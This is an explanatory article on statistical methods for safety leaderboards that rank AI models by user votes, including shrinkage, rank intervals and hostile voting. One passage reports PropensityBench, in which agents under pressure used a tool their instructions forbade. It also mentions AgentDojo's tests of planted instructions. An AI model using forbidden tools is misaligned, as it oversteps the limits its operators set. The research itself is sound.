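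LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduces the site's ranking software, gives an example listing the top ten models from a public set of roughly 140,000 votes. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with an interval of 1,118 to 1,131. An earlier preview version came second with 1,098 points, but its interval was much wider, from 1,082 to 1,114. The leader's interval lies entirely above the preview's, and four other models' intervals reach above 1,082. Among these ten models, the preview could therefore rank anywhere from second to sixth, while the leader's first place was secure.

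Kovuru and Jannu calculate a similar range by simulation. They draw a random rating for each model from its range of uncertainty, rank the results and repeat 2,000 times. In their example of five agents with 80 to 87 votes each, the top agent came first in 97.3% of draws, but the intervals of adjacently ranked agents still overlapped.

If the ten models on the imaginary site were equally good, their rank ranges in a category would usually all run from first to tenth. Publishing those ranges would stop readers from choosing a model because of four or five lucky votes.

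### Choosing which models to compare

A site can also use its next votes more efficiently. Chiang and colleagues proposed choosing pairs according to how much one more vote would reduce the uncertainty. If a pair has n votes so far and v measures how much its results vary, the chance of choosing that pair is proportional to

√(v/n) − √(v/(n + 1))

If v is the same for two pairs, a pair with one vote is about 20 times as likely to come up next as a pair with ten.

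In a simulation based on 213,576 real votes, random pairing needed 6,800 votes to estimate the win rates between all pairs of models to a set precision, while the new pairing rule needed 4,400, or 35% fewer. The difference was much smaller for the models' ratings, where random pairing needed 17,200 votes and the new rule needed 16,400, or 5% fewer. A Bradley-Terry rating already combines evidence from many pairs, so it gains less from extra votes on a particular pair.

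The rule can also fail when samples are very small. If the first few votes on a pair all go the same way, the pair may appear to have no variation, and the rule would stop choosing it. A site would need to collect a minimum number of votes on every pair before relying on the rule.

Kovuru and Jannu also favor new models and closely matched pairs. A vote between evenly matched models provides nearly three times as much information about their ratings as a vote where the favorite wins 90% of the time. This advice makes sense for ranking, but a safety site that followed it too closely would show many battles between two good refusals and few in which a weak model might give dangerous help.

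Uneven pairing makes raw win rates even less comparable, so the site also has to correct for it. Chiang and colleagues weight each vote in inverse proportion to the chance that its pair of models was selected. Arena still reweights votes, although under its 2026 policy it typically chooses models uniformly, with extra battles for new and leading ones. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, giving more weight to battles involving rarely seen models widened the confidence intervals and produced more ties.

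Better pairing cannot make up for a severe shortage of votes. Even if it cut the number of votes needed by 35%, a requirement of 780 would fall only to about 510, which is more than the hypothetical site has across all its models and categories.

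## How does shrinkage toward a global rating work?

When a model has few votes in a category, the site can use its global rating to help fill the gap. The simplest method, a hard fallback, is to show the global rating until the model reaches a minimum number of votes in the category, say 30, and then switch to the category rating. Shrinkage instead mixes the two ratings at every vote count, gradually giving the category rating more weight as votes arrive.

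The hard fallback causes a jump at the threshold. Suppose a model has a global win rate of 55% and has won 9 of its 29 votes on medical misinformation. The site shows 55%. If the model loses its next battle, the site shows 9 wins in 30, or 30%. One vote has lowered the displayed rate by 25 percentage points, although 30 votes are hardly better evidence than 29. With a higher threshold, the category rate would be based on more votes when it first appeared, but the site would show the global figure in more categories.

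Statisticians call analysing each category separately *no pooling* and treating all the votes as one set *complete pooling*. *A Deep Learning Method for Comparing Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2023) describes partial pooling as a compromise between the two. Shrinkage is partial pooling at every number of votes, while a hard fallback switches from complete pooling to no pooling at the threshold. Researchers also use shrinkage in fixed tests of AI models. In *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), the estimate for a question moves toward the average for all questions if a model has answered it only a few times, and stays close to the question's own results if there are many answers.

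### Adding imaginary votes

The easiest form of shrinkage adds k imaginary votes to the category and assumes that the model wins them at its global rate:

shrunk rate = (category wins + k × global rate) / (category votes + k)

With a global rate of 55% and k = 20, the imaginary votes add 11 wins. A model that has won five votes out of six then gets

(5 + 11) / (6 + 20) = 61.5%

instead of 83%. If it has won 50 out of 60, which is also 83%, it gets 61/80, or about 76%. The table compares this with a hard fallback at 30 votes:

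| Wins and votes in the category | Category rate | Hard fallback | Shrunk rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No votes | – | 55% | 55% |
| 5 of 6 | 83% | 55% | 61.5% |
| 20 of 24 | 83% | 55% | 70% |
| 25 of 30 | 83% | 83% | 72% |
| 50 of 60 | 83% | 83% | 76% |
| 500 of 600 | 83% | 83% | 82% |

Shrinkage also removes the jump in the medical example. Nine wins in 29 votes become 40.8%, and the next loss lowers that to 40.0%.

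The same formula is a weighted average of the category rate and the global rate. With n votes in the category, the category rate has a weight of n/(n + k) and the global rate has the rest, so the two count equally when n equals k. If k = 20, the category rate has a weight of 23% after six votes and 75% after 60.

*Don't Pass@k* (2025) uses such imaginary counts to score models on tests, and its method lets researchers include earlier evidence "when justified". When a safety site shrinks a model's jailbreak rating toward its global rating, it treats votes on categories such as privacy or hate speech as earlier evidence about jailbreaks. Whether that is justified depends on how similarly a model performs across categories, which also determines k.

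### How many imaginary votes?

The value of k should be small if models are much stronger in some categories than in others, and very large if every model is equally strong in all categories, because a model's global rating is then the best estimate of its rating in each category.

The calculation is easiest on the log-odds scale, the one that the Bradley-Terry formula uses. Let t² be the variance of models' true category strengths around their global ones, and let s² be the variance that chance adds to a category's result. The best weight for the category's own result is then

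weight = t² / (t² + s²)

*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) derives this formula for an AI system's results on small groups of people. It assumes that both kinds of variation follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The formula then weights each source of evidence in proportion to 1 divided by its variance, so the noisier source counts for less.

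For n votes between evenly matched models, the standard error is about 2/√n, so s² is about 4/n. Putting that into the formula gives

weight = t² / (t² + 4/n) = n / (n + 4/t²)

This weight equals the one from the imaginary-vote formula when k = 4/t². If t² is 0.2, k is 20. Eight votes then have an s² of 0.5 and get a weight of 0.2/0.7, or 0.29, while a hundred votes have an s² of 0.04 and get a weight of 0.2/0.24, or 0.83.

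The square root of 0.2 is about 0.45, which equals 78 Elo points. Choosing k = 20 therefore amounts to assuming that about two-thirds of category ratings lie within 78 points of the model's global rating. Other assumptions give very different values:

| Typical gap between category and global strength, in Elo points | k | Weight of 8 votes | Weight of 100 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 99 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
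| 78 | 20 | 0.29 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 12 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| 200 | 3 | 0.73 | 0.97 |

Under the same assumptions, the variance of the shrunk estimate is the weight multiplied by s². For eight votes and a t² of 0.2, the variance is about 0.14, which gives a typical error of 66 Elo points. The category's own rating would have a typical error of about 120 points, so shrinkage nearly halves the error. But using the global rating alone, without the eight votes, would give a typical error of 78 points. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the global rating, and that improvement is only as reliable as the assumption about t.

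4/n is also too low when battles are one-sided. If a model wins 90% of its votes, s² is about 11/n, so with the same t² of 0.2, k should be about 56. Correlated votes also make 4/n too low. If 100 votes come from ten prompts with ten votes each, and votes on each prompt are as correlated as in the earlier example, they carry only as much information as 25 independent votes. Their weight should then be 0.56 instead of 0.83.

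### Estimating k from sparse votes

A site has to estimate t². One method is empirical Bayes, which uses the recorded results to decide how much to shrink them. The gaps between models' category and global ratings vary partly because of real differences across categories and partly because of chance, so the variance of the observed gaps should be about t² + s². A site can measure that variance and subtract s², the part due to chance, to estimate t².

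The imaginary site with ten models and 12 categories has 120 gaps. Each category rating is based on eight votes, so s² is 0.5. If the observed gaps have a variance of 0.7, the estimate of t² is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, and k is 20.

But 120 gaps give only a rough estimate of the variance. If the gaps are independent and follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval around 0.7 runs from about 0.52 to 0.88. That puts t² between 0.02 and 0.38 and k between about 11 and 180, so the weight of eight votes could be anywhere from 4% to 43%. With real gaps, the estimate can be even rougher, because a model that wins all eight of its votes can have an infinite rating.

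A separate t² for each category would be better in principle, since models may differ more from their global ratings on jailbreaks than on truthfulness. With ten models, however, each category has only ten gaps from which to estimate t². Even if the true t² were 0.2, the variance of those gaps would fall below 0.5 about 30% of the time, making the estimate of t² negative. The usual remedy is to set the estimate to zero, which makes k infinite and gives every model its global rating in that category, hiding any real differences between that category and the rest. A small site therefore has little choice but to assume one t² for all its categories.

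The site chooses k by cross-validation. It divides its votes into, say, ten parts, fits the ratings on nine of them with a particular k, and checks how much probability those ratings give to the votes in the tenth. It repeats this with each part left out in turn, tries other values of k, and keeps the one that predicts best. Glickman recommends looking at the whole curve of results as well as its highest point, because a flat curve means that many values of k predict about equally well. He also warns that very small or lopsided sets of votes may not contain enough information for a stable choice. In that case he suggests expert judgment or a Bayesian analysis with the amount of shrinkage specified in advance.

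Glickman advises matching the test to the prediction that people want to make. A safety site's ratings are meant to predict how models will handle new prompts, so when the site divides the votes, it should leave whole prompts out of the fitted set. If some votes on a prompt stayed in, the ratings would already reflect how voters judged its two answers, and k would probably come out too small.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial that compared novices with and without access to AI models on five tasks. Few participants completed the individual tasks, so the researchers pooled evidence across tasks after the fact, using cross-validation to choose among several pooling methods. They estimated that people with AI access were 1.32 times as likely to complete the core tasks, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Even after pooling, the data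 could not rule out that AI access made no difference or reduced their chances. The methods broadly agreed about the pooled result but disagreed about individual tasks. Category ratings on a safety site are like those individual tasks, so they are the figures most sensitive to how the site pools its votes.

### Phantom opponents

If a site uses Bradley-Terry ratings instead of win rates, imaginary votes need an opponent. Glickman describes two ways to supply one, and both also prevent infinite ratings.

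The first adds what he calls pseudo-games. Every pair of models gets δ extra wins in each direction, where δ can be a fraction. To choose δ, Glickman suggests asking how likely a player should be to win again after winning a single game. If that probability is q, then

δ = (1 − q) / (2q − 1)

Someone who thinks one win should imply a 75% chance of another would set δ to 0.5. Five wins in five games then count as 5.5 wins in six games, or 92%, and the estimated lead falls from infinity to about 417 Elo points.

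The second method adds a phantom player whose strength is fixed at zero. Each real competitor gets ρ wins and ρ losses against it. If a model has strength θ and F(θ) is its chance of beating the phantom, these games add

ρ × [log F(θ) + log(1 − F(θ))]

to the log-likelihood that the fit maximises. The expression is greatest when θ is zero, so the extra games pull every strength toward zero. Near zero it is approximately a constant minus ρθ²/4.

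Adding these artificial games has almost the same effect as a ridge penalty, a standard statistical method that subtracts λθ² for each model to discourage extreme values. A phantom with ρ wins and losses corresponds to a λ of about ρ/4, and pseudo-games among J models correspond to a λ of about δJ/4. The match is poorer for very strong or very weak models, because the phantom's penalty grows roughly linearly there, while the ridge penalty grows with the square of the strength and shrinks their ratings more.

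The number of phantom games also corresponds to k. A ridge penalty with λ = 1/(2t²) is equivalent to assuming that strengths follow a normal distribution with variance t². Since ρ is about 4λ, it should be about 2/t², which makes the total number of phantom games, 2ρ, about 4/t². If t² is 0.2, each model would get ten wins and ten losses, the same 20 imaginary votes as before.

Glickman tested his methods on the 2,430 games of the 2025 Major League Baseball season. He used cross-validation to choose a ρ of 40, which gives each team 80 phantom games on top of its 162 real ones. By the weight formula, a team should keep 162/242, or 67%, of its original strength. The strongest team, the Milwaukee Brewers, went from 0.386 to 0.258, keeping 67% of its original strength. The weakest, the Colorado Rockies, went from −0.979 to −0.629, keeping 64%. The Brewers' predicted chance of beating the Rockies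 fell from 79.7% to 70.8%.

Shrinkage hardly changed the order of the teams, because they had all played the same number of games and so were pulled by similar fractions. On a site with unequal vote counts, shrinkage can reverse the order. Suppose one model is 200 Elo points above average after eight votes and another is 100 points above average after 800. With k = 20, the first falls to 57 points above average and the second only to 98.

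A very weak penalty keeps the ratings finite but gives almost no protection against a lucky start. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) fits ratings to battles between AI models with a λ of 0.01, which corresponds to less than a tenth of one phantom vote per model. With that penalty, if two models met only each other and one won all five battles, the winner would still lead by about 810 Elo points.

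### Each model's own global rating

Glickman's phantom has the same strength for every competitor, so his method pulls all of them toward a common centre. It is not a fallback to a model's own global rating, but a small adaptation of it would be. For each model, the site could set the phantom's strength to that model's global strength, g. The added term becomes

ρ × [log F(θ − g) + log(1 − F(θ − g))]

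which is greatest when the category strength θ equals g. A model with no votes in the category gets exactly its global rating, and real votes gradually move it away. Glickman's paper does not propose this version or test it.

The choice of target can matter as much as the choice of k. Suppose a model has a global rating of 1,600 on a site where the average is 1,500, and its eight votes on financial fraud suggest a rating of 1,400. With a weight of 0.29 on those votes, shrinkage toward the site average gives about 1,471, while shrinkage toward the model's own global rating gives about 1,543. The global rating is the better target if models that do well overall usually do well on fraud too; otherwise, the site average is safer.

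A model's lead in the global rating can differ from the average of its leads in each category. Suppose model A leads model B by 400 Elo points on jailbreaks, where it wins 91% of their battles, and the two are level on privacy. If both categories have equal numbers of votes, A wins about 70% overall, which corresponds to a lead of 151 points, while the average of the two leads is 200. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) points out that with several models, there may be no single set of scores that reproduces all the averaged win rates.

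The mix of votes also matters. If most of a model's votes are on privacy, its global rating is mainly a privacy rating, and shrinkage would pull its child safety and self-harm ratings toward that privacy rating. A site could reduce this problem by giving each category equal weight in the global rating. It should also allow for error in the global rating itself, which is typically at least 35 Elo points for a model with 100 votes in total.

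### Does shrinkage improve predictions?

Ragain, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2018), in *Improving pairwise comparison models using Empirical Bayes shrinkage*, tested shrinkage on sports results and an online survey. They usually pulled ratings toward the point where all competitors are equally strong. Their formula has the same form as the weight t²/(t² + s²), but replaces the single variances with tables that also show how errors in different ratings are related.

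Those relations matter because some comparisons are much better supported than others. For example, the National Football League (NFL) has two conferences, and teams mostly play within their own. A season's results are therefore much better evidence for comparing two teams in the same conference than two in different ones.

Ragain and colleagues first simulated NFL seasons using the real schedule and invented team strengths, so that they could compare the estimates with the truth. Shrinkage reduced the mean squared error of the strengths by 51% and the error in the predicted win probabilities by 12%. They then fitted ratings to half the real games of a season and predicted teams' win percentages in the other half:

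| Data | Error without shrinkage | Error with shrinkage | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFL, 2016 | 0.0591 | 0.0491 | 16.8% |
| National Basketball Association, 2016 | 0.0104 | 0.0094 | 9.1% |

Half an NFL season is eight games per team, the same as the number of votes per model in each category on the imaginary site. The errors are mean squared errors, and their square roots show that the typical error in a team's predicted win percentage fell from about 24 points to 22. Much of the remaining error was luck in the eight games being predicted, which no method could remove. Basketball teams had about 41 games each for fitting, so they had less to gain from shrinkage. Predictions of individual basketball games improved by less than 1%.

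The gain also depended on how the researchers measured uncertainty. Shrinkage improved the predictions by 16.8% when they simulated new results with the fitted ratings, but by only 0.9% when they resampled the recorded NFL games. Many pairs of teams had met only once, so their result was the same in every new sample that included it. A site with one vote per pair would also have to choose between resampling and simulation.

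In baseball, Ragain and colleagues shrank batters' ratings toward the average for batters and pitchers' ratings toward the average for pitchers. With ratings fitted on 5% of the data, this reduced the error in players' predicted success rates by up to 17.2%. They also note that someone who knows the subject could choose a different target, which would allow the use of a model's global rating. But they measured gains only from shrinking toward common or group averages, so their results support shrinkage in general but don't show that a global rating is a good target.

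### Pooling across groups of voters

Prolific's HUMAINE project comes closer to falling back on each model's own rating, though it pools across groups of voters instead of categories of prompts. Petrova and colleagues give each AI model a global strength on each question, plus adjustments for voters' age, ethnicity and politics. The number τ controls the size of these adjustments and plays the same role as t. They estimate τ from the votes, separately for age, ethnicity and politics.

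The prior for τ favors small values, with a mean of 1/12, which corresponds to a typical combined adjustment of less than about 30 Elo points. Group differences therefore have to show up clearly in the votes before they affect the ratings much.

Some differences between groups in HUMAINE survived shrinkage. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. So shrinkage does not necessarily erase real differences if there are enough votes. Each group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons of 28 models, or at least 130 per model on average. Eight votes per model in a category would have been too few to support the same conclusion.

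*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), a later analysis of HUMAINE votes, instead pulls the results toward an even split with Laplace smoothing, which adds one imaginary vote to each side of a comparison. It also limits the analysis to 15 models so that the votes within each group link them well enough. The smallest ethnic group still had 1,392 votes, about 13 per pair of models, so the two added votes would have changed the average pair's result only slightly. On the hypothetical safety site, with less than one real vote per pair, the added votes would outnumber the real ones.

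### Ratings for individual prompts

A global rating treats votes from all other categories as equally relevant, although a vote on a fake bank message probably tells us more about investment scams than about hate speech. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that borrows mainly from similar prompts. It uses language models trained to read a prompt and predict each competing model's Bradley-Terry strength on that prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula then converts two models' strengths into the chance that one beats the other. A global rating is the special case in which each model's strength is the same for every prompt.

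Frick and colleagues wanted rankings for narrow uses such as SQL, a language for querying databases. Only 0.6% of Chatbot Arena's prompts involve SQL. They estimate that a stable separate ranking would need 3,000 to 5,000 SQL votes, which would require around a million votes in total. Averaging their method's predictions over 100 to 250 prompts from a category gives a ranking close to one fitted separately for that category.

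The method needs no votes on those prompts, but it needs a very large number of votes for training. Frick and colleagues used up to 1.5 million, covering 130 models. In a test on 41,507 other votes, the trained system's improvement over the global ranking was several times the global ranking's improvement over a coin toss. The global ranking therefore missed a great deal of variation between prompts.

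The system also sent each prompt to whichever model it predicted would do best, using differences between models that an overall average hides. In January 2025, the best version of this router scored 1,389 on Chatbot Arena, 25 points above the strongest single model available to it. The router's score in its worst category was 51 points above that model's score in its own worst category.

A site with a few hundred votes could not train such a system itself. It could apply one trained on Chatbot Arena's votes to its own prompts, but the predictions would reflect the preferences of Arena's voters, who rarely chose a refusal on safety grounds. The system might accurately predict what those voters would like and still rank the models badly on jailbreak resistance.

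One part of the method could be more useful to a safety site. To make use of votes that both answers are bad, Frick and colleagues imagine an extra "bad" model with a strength of zero. If A and B have strengths a and b, then

P(both bad) = 1 / (1 + exp(a) + exp(b))

Voters reject both answers a third of the time when both strengths are zero, and about 5% of the time when both are 2.3. Like Glickman's phantom, the imaginary model gives the scale a fixed point, but this one comes from votes that people actually cast. Unlike ordinary Bradley-Terry ratings, these can therefore distinguish two models that voters find equally good from two that they find equally bad.

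### Which rule do voting sites use?

TTS Arena pulls ratings lightly toward the average of all models, not toward each model's own rating elsewhere, to stop small samples from producing absurd numbers. It says the effect disappears within a few hundred votes, but does not publish the strength of the pull. Arena avoids the problem of small samples for new models by leaving them off its list until they reach its minimum vote count.

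In their public announcement of the site, TSArena's makers give no fallback rule or minimum number of votes for a category, and they do not say whether they use shrinkage. There is therefore no basis for assuming that they set a minimum or use shrinkage.

Readers need to know the rule to interpret a category score. With a global rate of 55% and k = 20, a displayed rate of 62% could come from five wins in six votes or from 63 wins in 100. If the site published k, the global rate and the number of category votes alongside the displayed rate, anyone could calculate the category's win rate before shrinkage.

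## When does the fallback hide a safety failure?

A fallback to the global rating assumes that a model is about as strong in each category as it is overall. If a model is much weaker in one category, the fallback raises its score there, and raises it more when the category has fewer votes.

Suppose a model wins 65% of its votes overall but would win only 30% of votes on jailbreak prompts in the long run. It has won two of its first eight jailbreak votes. With k = 20 imaginary votes, the site shows

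(2 + 20 × 0.65) / (8 + 20) = 15/28 = 53.6%

which looks slightly better than average. Even if the model had lost all eight votes, the site would show 46.4%. As votes arrive, the displayed rate gets closer to the truth, but slowly:

| Jailbreak votes | Displayed win rate, on average |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65% |
| 8 | 55% |
| 15 | 50% |
| 50 | 40% |
| 120 | 35% |

On average, the model drops below 50% only after 15 votes and below 40% only after 50. Giving each of ten models 50 jailbreak votes would take 250 votes, since each vote counts for two models. That is about six times as many as the imaginary site has in a category.

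### Better on average, worse for the unusual model

Suppose the site also has nine ordinary models, each of which wins about half its votes both overall and on jailbreaks. With eight jailbreak votes per model, the typical errors (root mean squared errors, in percentage points) are:

| | Without shrinkage | With shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| Each ordinary model | 18 | 5 |
| The model with the jailbreak weakness | 16 | 25 |
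| All ten models together | 18 | 9 |

Shrinkage halves the error across the site, but it makes the estimate worse for the one model that is most important to find in a safety test.

The same thing happens to any model whose category strength is far enough from its global strength. On the log-odds scale, if t² is the variance of the true gaps and s² is the variance due to chance, shrinkage increases a model's expected squared error when its own gap is larger than

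√(2t² + s²)

With the earlier values of 0.2 and 0.5, the limit is 0.95, or about 165 Elo points. If the gaps follow a bell curve, only about four of the imaginary site's 120 category ratings would fall beyond it, two of them on the weak side.

The example model's gap is about 255 points. Under the bell curve for k = 20, only about one rating in 1,900 would be that far below the model's global rating. Because of this built-in assumption that such a large weakness is very rare, the formula treats two wins in eight as mostly bad luck.

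A different assumption gives a very different answer. Suppose one in 20 models with a 65% overall record is weak on jailbreaks and wins only 30% of the time there, while the other 19 still win 65%. A weak model is about 14 times as likely as the others to win two times in eight, so the chance that this model is weak is about 42%. Its true rate is then either 30% or 65%, and the displayed 53.6% is wrong in both cases. Reporting the 42% chance instead would give readers a good reason to test the model further.

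### What does the global rating contain?

If the global rating comes from general chat votes, the fallback mixes perceived quality into the safety score. *PropensityBench* (2025) suggests that chat ratings are a very weak indicator of safety. It gave AI agents a task and two tools, a safe one that always returned an error and a working one that the instructions clearly forbade. It then sent increasingly urgent messages and counted how often each model used the forbidden tool.

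The rate of misbehavior ranged from 10.5% of scenarios for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its correlation with the models' LMArena ratings was only about 0.10, with higher-rated models slightly more likely to misbehave. The test put agents under pressure, so the result may differ for ordinary jailbreaks. But Arena's voters also tend to punish refusals, which is another reason not to use their ratings as a target for a safety score.

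A global rating from a site's own safety votes is a better target, although it can also reflect perceived quality. Model A from the earlier example has a warm style that wins 70% of battles when both answers are safe. If it gives dangerous help on 30% of jailbreak prompts and never in the other 11 categories, its win rate is 50.5% on jailbreaks and about 68% overall. After eight jailbreak votes, the site would on average show its jailbreak win rate as 63%, and most of the increase over 50.5% would come from its style.

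Votes don't reveal a weakness that all the models share, with or without shrinkage. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) found that privacy and impersonation were problems across the models it tested.

### Do models that resist one harm resist others?

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for the fallback. The researchers tested 16 models, most of them at several settings, on jailbreak prompts in ten languages and 18 categories of harm. Models that refused one kind of harm generally refused the others. In a factor analysis, which looks for shared patterns behind many results, the strongest pattern accounted for 7.37 times as much variation as the next. The researchers had required a ratio of 3 before treating safety as a single quality.

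The result was weaker on a second set of prompts, where the ratio was 3.31, which Zhang and colleagues call borderline. Even on the first set, the most difficult categories differed from model to model. Fraud was among the categories whose difficulty ranking varied most.

All these prompts also tested the same behaviour, refusing a harmful request. Results differ when a test includes other kinds of safety. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed 134 models on eight benchmarks. A single factor explained 47% of the variation between models, while three factors explained 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

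Results on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two sets of harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Refusal strictness correlated at 0.65 with contextual harm but only 0.01 with truthfulness. Models that did well on the two sets of harmful requests tended to do badly on a test of over-refusal, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77.

These correlations can be turned into rough values of k. Suppose that models' overall strengths typically lie 100 Elo points from the average, and that each category adds its own independent deviation. If two categories correlate at r, then

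k ≈ 12 × r / (1 − r)

| Results compared | Correlation | Suitable k |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench and SORRY-Bench | 0.89 | 98 |
| Refusal strictness and contextual harm | 0.65 | 22 |
| Refusal strictness and truthfulness | 0.01 | 0.1 |

The correlations come from benchmarks, so votes might need different values, but no single k could suit all three rows. Borrowing between TSArena's jailbreak resistance and harm refusal categories looks reasonable, but the fallback should borrow almost nothing from either when it estimates a model's truthfulness score. If a category consists mainly of harmless requests that sound risky, a strong record of refusals elsewhere suggests the model will do worse there, and the fallback would move its score in the wrong direction.

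Similar names don't show that two categories belong together. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 48 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks meant to measure the same concept often ranked models quite differently. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, some of the correlations between these benchmarks were negative.

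Safety benchmarks for AI agents agree even less. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) ranked 12 models on four benchmarks and measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings match. W was 0.10, below the average of 0.25 expected from four random rankings. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on two of the benchmarks and the safest on a third, AgentDojo, which tests resistance to planted instructions. A fallback based on any one of these benchmarks could have been badly wrong about results on the others.

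A small site could not answer the question from its own data. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), two agent benchmarks appeared to trade off in a small group of models, but the trade-off disappeared when the group grew.

Votes may also make categories look more alike than they are. Desai and colleagues found that a shared scoring method predicted agreement between benchmarks better than a shared concept did. On a voting site, every category has the same kind of voters and the same ballot question. If those voters like warm, detailed answers, the same models will do well in every category. Cross-validation would then favor a large k, because borrowed ratings would predict the votes, even if they predicted dangerous help poorly.

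### Side effects on tables, intervals and ranks

Shrinkage makes category tables resemble the overall table. With k = 20 and the same spread of 100 Elo points, models' true strengths in two categories correlate at about 0.62. After eight votes per model, their displayed ratings correlate at about 0.85. Someone who calculated correlations from the displayed ratings might conclude that models are consistent across categories and that the fallback is therefore safe, even though the fallback produced much of that consistency.

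Confidence intervals can also become too narrow if the site counts its 20 imaginary votes as real ones. For two wins in eight real votes, the Wilson interval runs from 7% to 59%. Adding the imaginary votes makes it 15 wins in 28, and the interval then runs from 36% to 70%, which excludes the model's true rate of 30%.

Unequal vote counts can change the ranking even when models are equally weak against jailbreaks. Suppose two models both win 65% overall and 30% on jailbreaks, but one has eight jailbreak votes and the other has 80. On average, the site shows the first at 55% and the second at 37%. A third model that wins 45% both overall and on jailbreaks would rank between them, below the first model even though it resists jailbreaks much better. A developer whose model has a high global rating and a hidden weakness would benefit if visitors rarely tested for that weakness.

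### The cost of false alarms

Showing the raw rates instead would create many more false alarms. If all ten models had a 50% chance of winning each vote in every category, about 17 of the 120 category results would still show two or fewer wins in eight votes. The model with the real jailbreak weakness would score that low only 55% of the time, so it might not be among the low results.

False alarms also do harm, because readers might switch from a safe model to a less safe one, and a developer might respond by making its model refuse more harmless requests. Ragain and colleagues defend shrinkage on the grounds that it makes estimates vary less and predict better, although it also biases them. They cite a well-known analysis by Efron and Morris, who estimated baseball batters' skill from a small number of attempts by pulling each estimate toward the average.

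That trade makes sense for baseball, where underrating one unusual player does little damage, and for a safety site that wants the smallest average error. But a site that is supposed to warn people about dangerous models shouldn't aim for the smallest average error, because one hidden failure may matter more than small errors in nine other ratings. When a model's raw rate is low, such a site should investigate before giving a verdict.

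### Safer ways to show a thin category

A site can present the same eight votes in several ways:

| Display | What readers see for the example model | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Shrunk rate alone | 53.6% | Hides the weakness |
| Raw rate and votes | 25%, from 2 wins in 8 | Also alarming for many ordinary models |
| Both rates and the weight | 25% raw, 53.6% adjusted, with 29% of the weight on jailbreak votes | Harder to read |
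| Interval from the category's own votes | 7% to 59% | Too wide for a useful rank |
| "Not enough votes" | No score | Gives no warning |

Showing both rates is much better than showing only the shrunk rate, because readers can see that the two differ and that the reassuring shrunk rate comes mostly from other categories.

Ranking by the lower end of the interval, as TTS Arena does, helps only if the interval comes from real votes in the category. The lower end for the example model is 7% with only those votes, but 36% if imaginary votes also count.

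A leaderboard could also highlight each model's worst category. The *Alignment Leaderboard*, which uses automated tests of 37 behaviours, has a "Weak Spot" column beside the overall score. This would prevent a good average from hiding a bad result, but it needs a lot of data. With eight votes in each of 12 categories, about 85% of ordinary models would have at least one category with a win rate of 25% or less.

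A site could also borrow from similar categories only. If the example model had won 35% of a large number of votes on harm refusal, shrinking its jailbreak rate toward that figure would give (2 + 7)/28, or about 32%, which is very close to the true rate. But on a small site, the similar categories will also have few votes. The site could instead shrink the rate toward the jailbreak record of the same developer's other models, since Li and colleagues found that models from the same organisation had more similar safety results than models from different ones. Nobody seems to have tested either approach on safety votes.

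The formula can also shrink large gaps less than small ones. Zhang and colleagues use a horseshoe prior, which pulls most estimates close to zero but leaves a large one mostly unchanged if the data support it strongly. They apply it to differences in how hard a prompt is across languages, with 1.9 million responses. On a site with eight votes per rating, the evidence would rarely be strong enough for an unusual model to stand out.

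When a category has this few votes, the best choice is to print "not enough votes" along with the tally and leave the model out of the category ranking. The site can then test the model directly for a weakness. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten prompts, each chosen based on the model's earlier answers, produced rankings that correlated at 0.92 to 0.94 with those from HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and the over-refusal test. A site could run such a test on every model without waiting for more votes. The short test would still miss the same problems as the full benchmark, and someone would have to recalibrate it as models change.

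## How far can a few bad votes change the ranking?

When a model has only eight votes in a category, changing one vote can raise its win rate from 50% to 62.5%, a difference of about 89 Elo points. On Arena's text leaderboard, where the average model has about 43,000 votes, changing one vote moves a win rate by about 0.002 percentage points.

The earlier margins of error covered only luck among honest votes. Some voters click at random, and others want a particular model to win.

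### Careless and hostile votes

Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, measured the damage on about 55,000 published Chatbot Arena votes covering 64 models. They treated the ranking from those votes as correct, replaced some of the votes with bad ones, and recalculated the ranks of three models:

| Model | Original rank | With 10% random votes | With 10% hostile votes |
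|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21 | 21 | 17 |
| Mistral 7B | 36 | 41 | 29 |
| Llama 2 13B | 39 | 34 | 28 |

Random votes moved one model up five places and another down five. They favor nobody, so the direction was luck. On average they only pull win rates toward 50%. If a share r of the votes is random, a model that would otherwise win a share p wins

(1 − r) × p + r/2

If 10% of votes are random, a 60% win rate becomes 59%, and a lead of 70 Elo points becomes 63. Random votes also make small differences harder to detect, raising the number of votes a site needs to detect a 55% win rate from 780 to about 970.

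Zhao and colleagues assume that hostile voters could supply 10% of a model's votes. They consider this realistic for a new model because Arena showed new models more often. Hostile voters always choose their own model, so if they cast a share r of its votes and it would otherwise win a share p, its win rate becomes (1 − r) × p + r. With r at 10%, a model that deserves 50% gets 55%, a gain of 35 Elo points. All three models in the test rose. Zhao and colleagues had no way to estimate how many real voters are careless.

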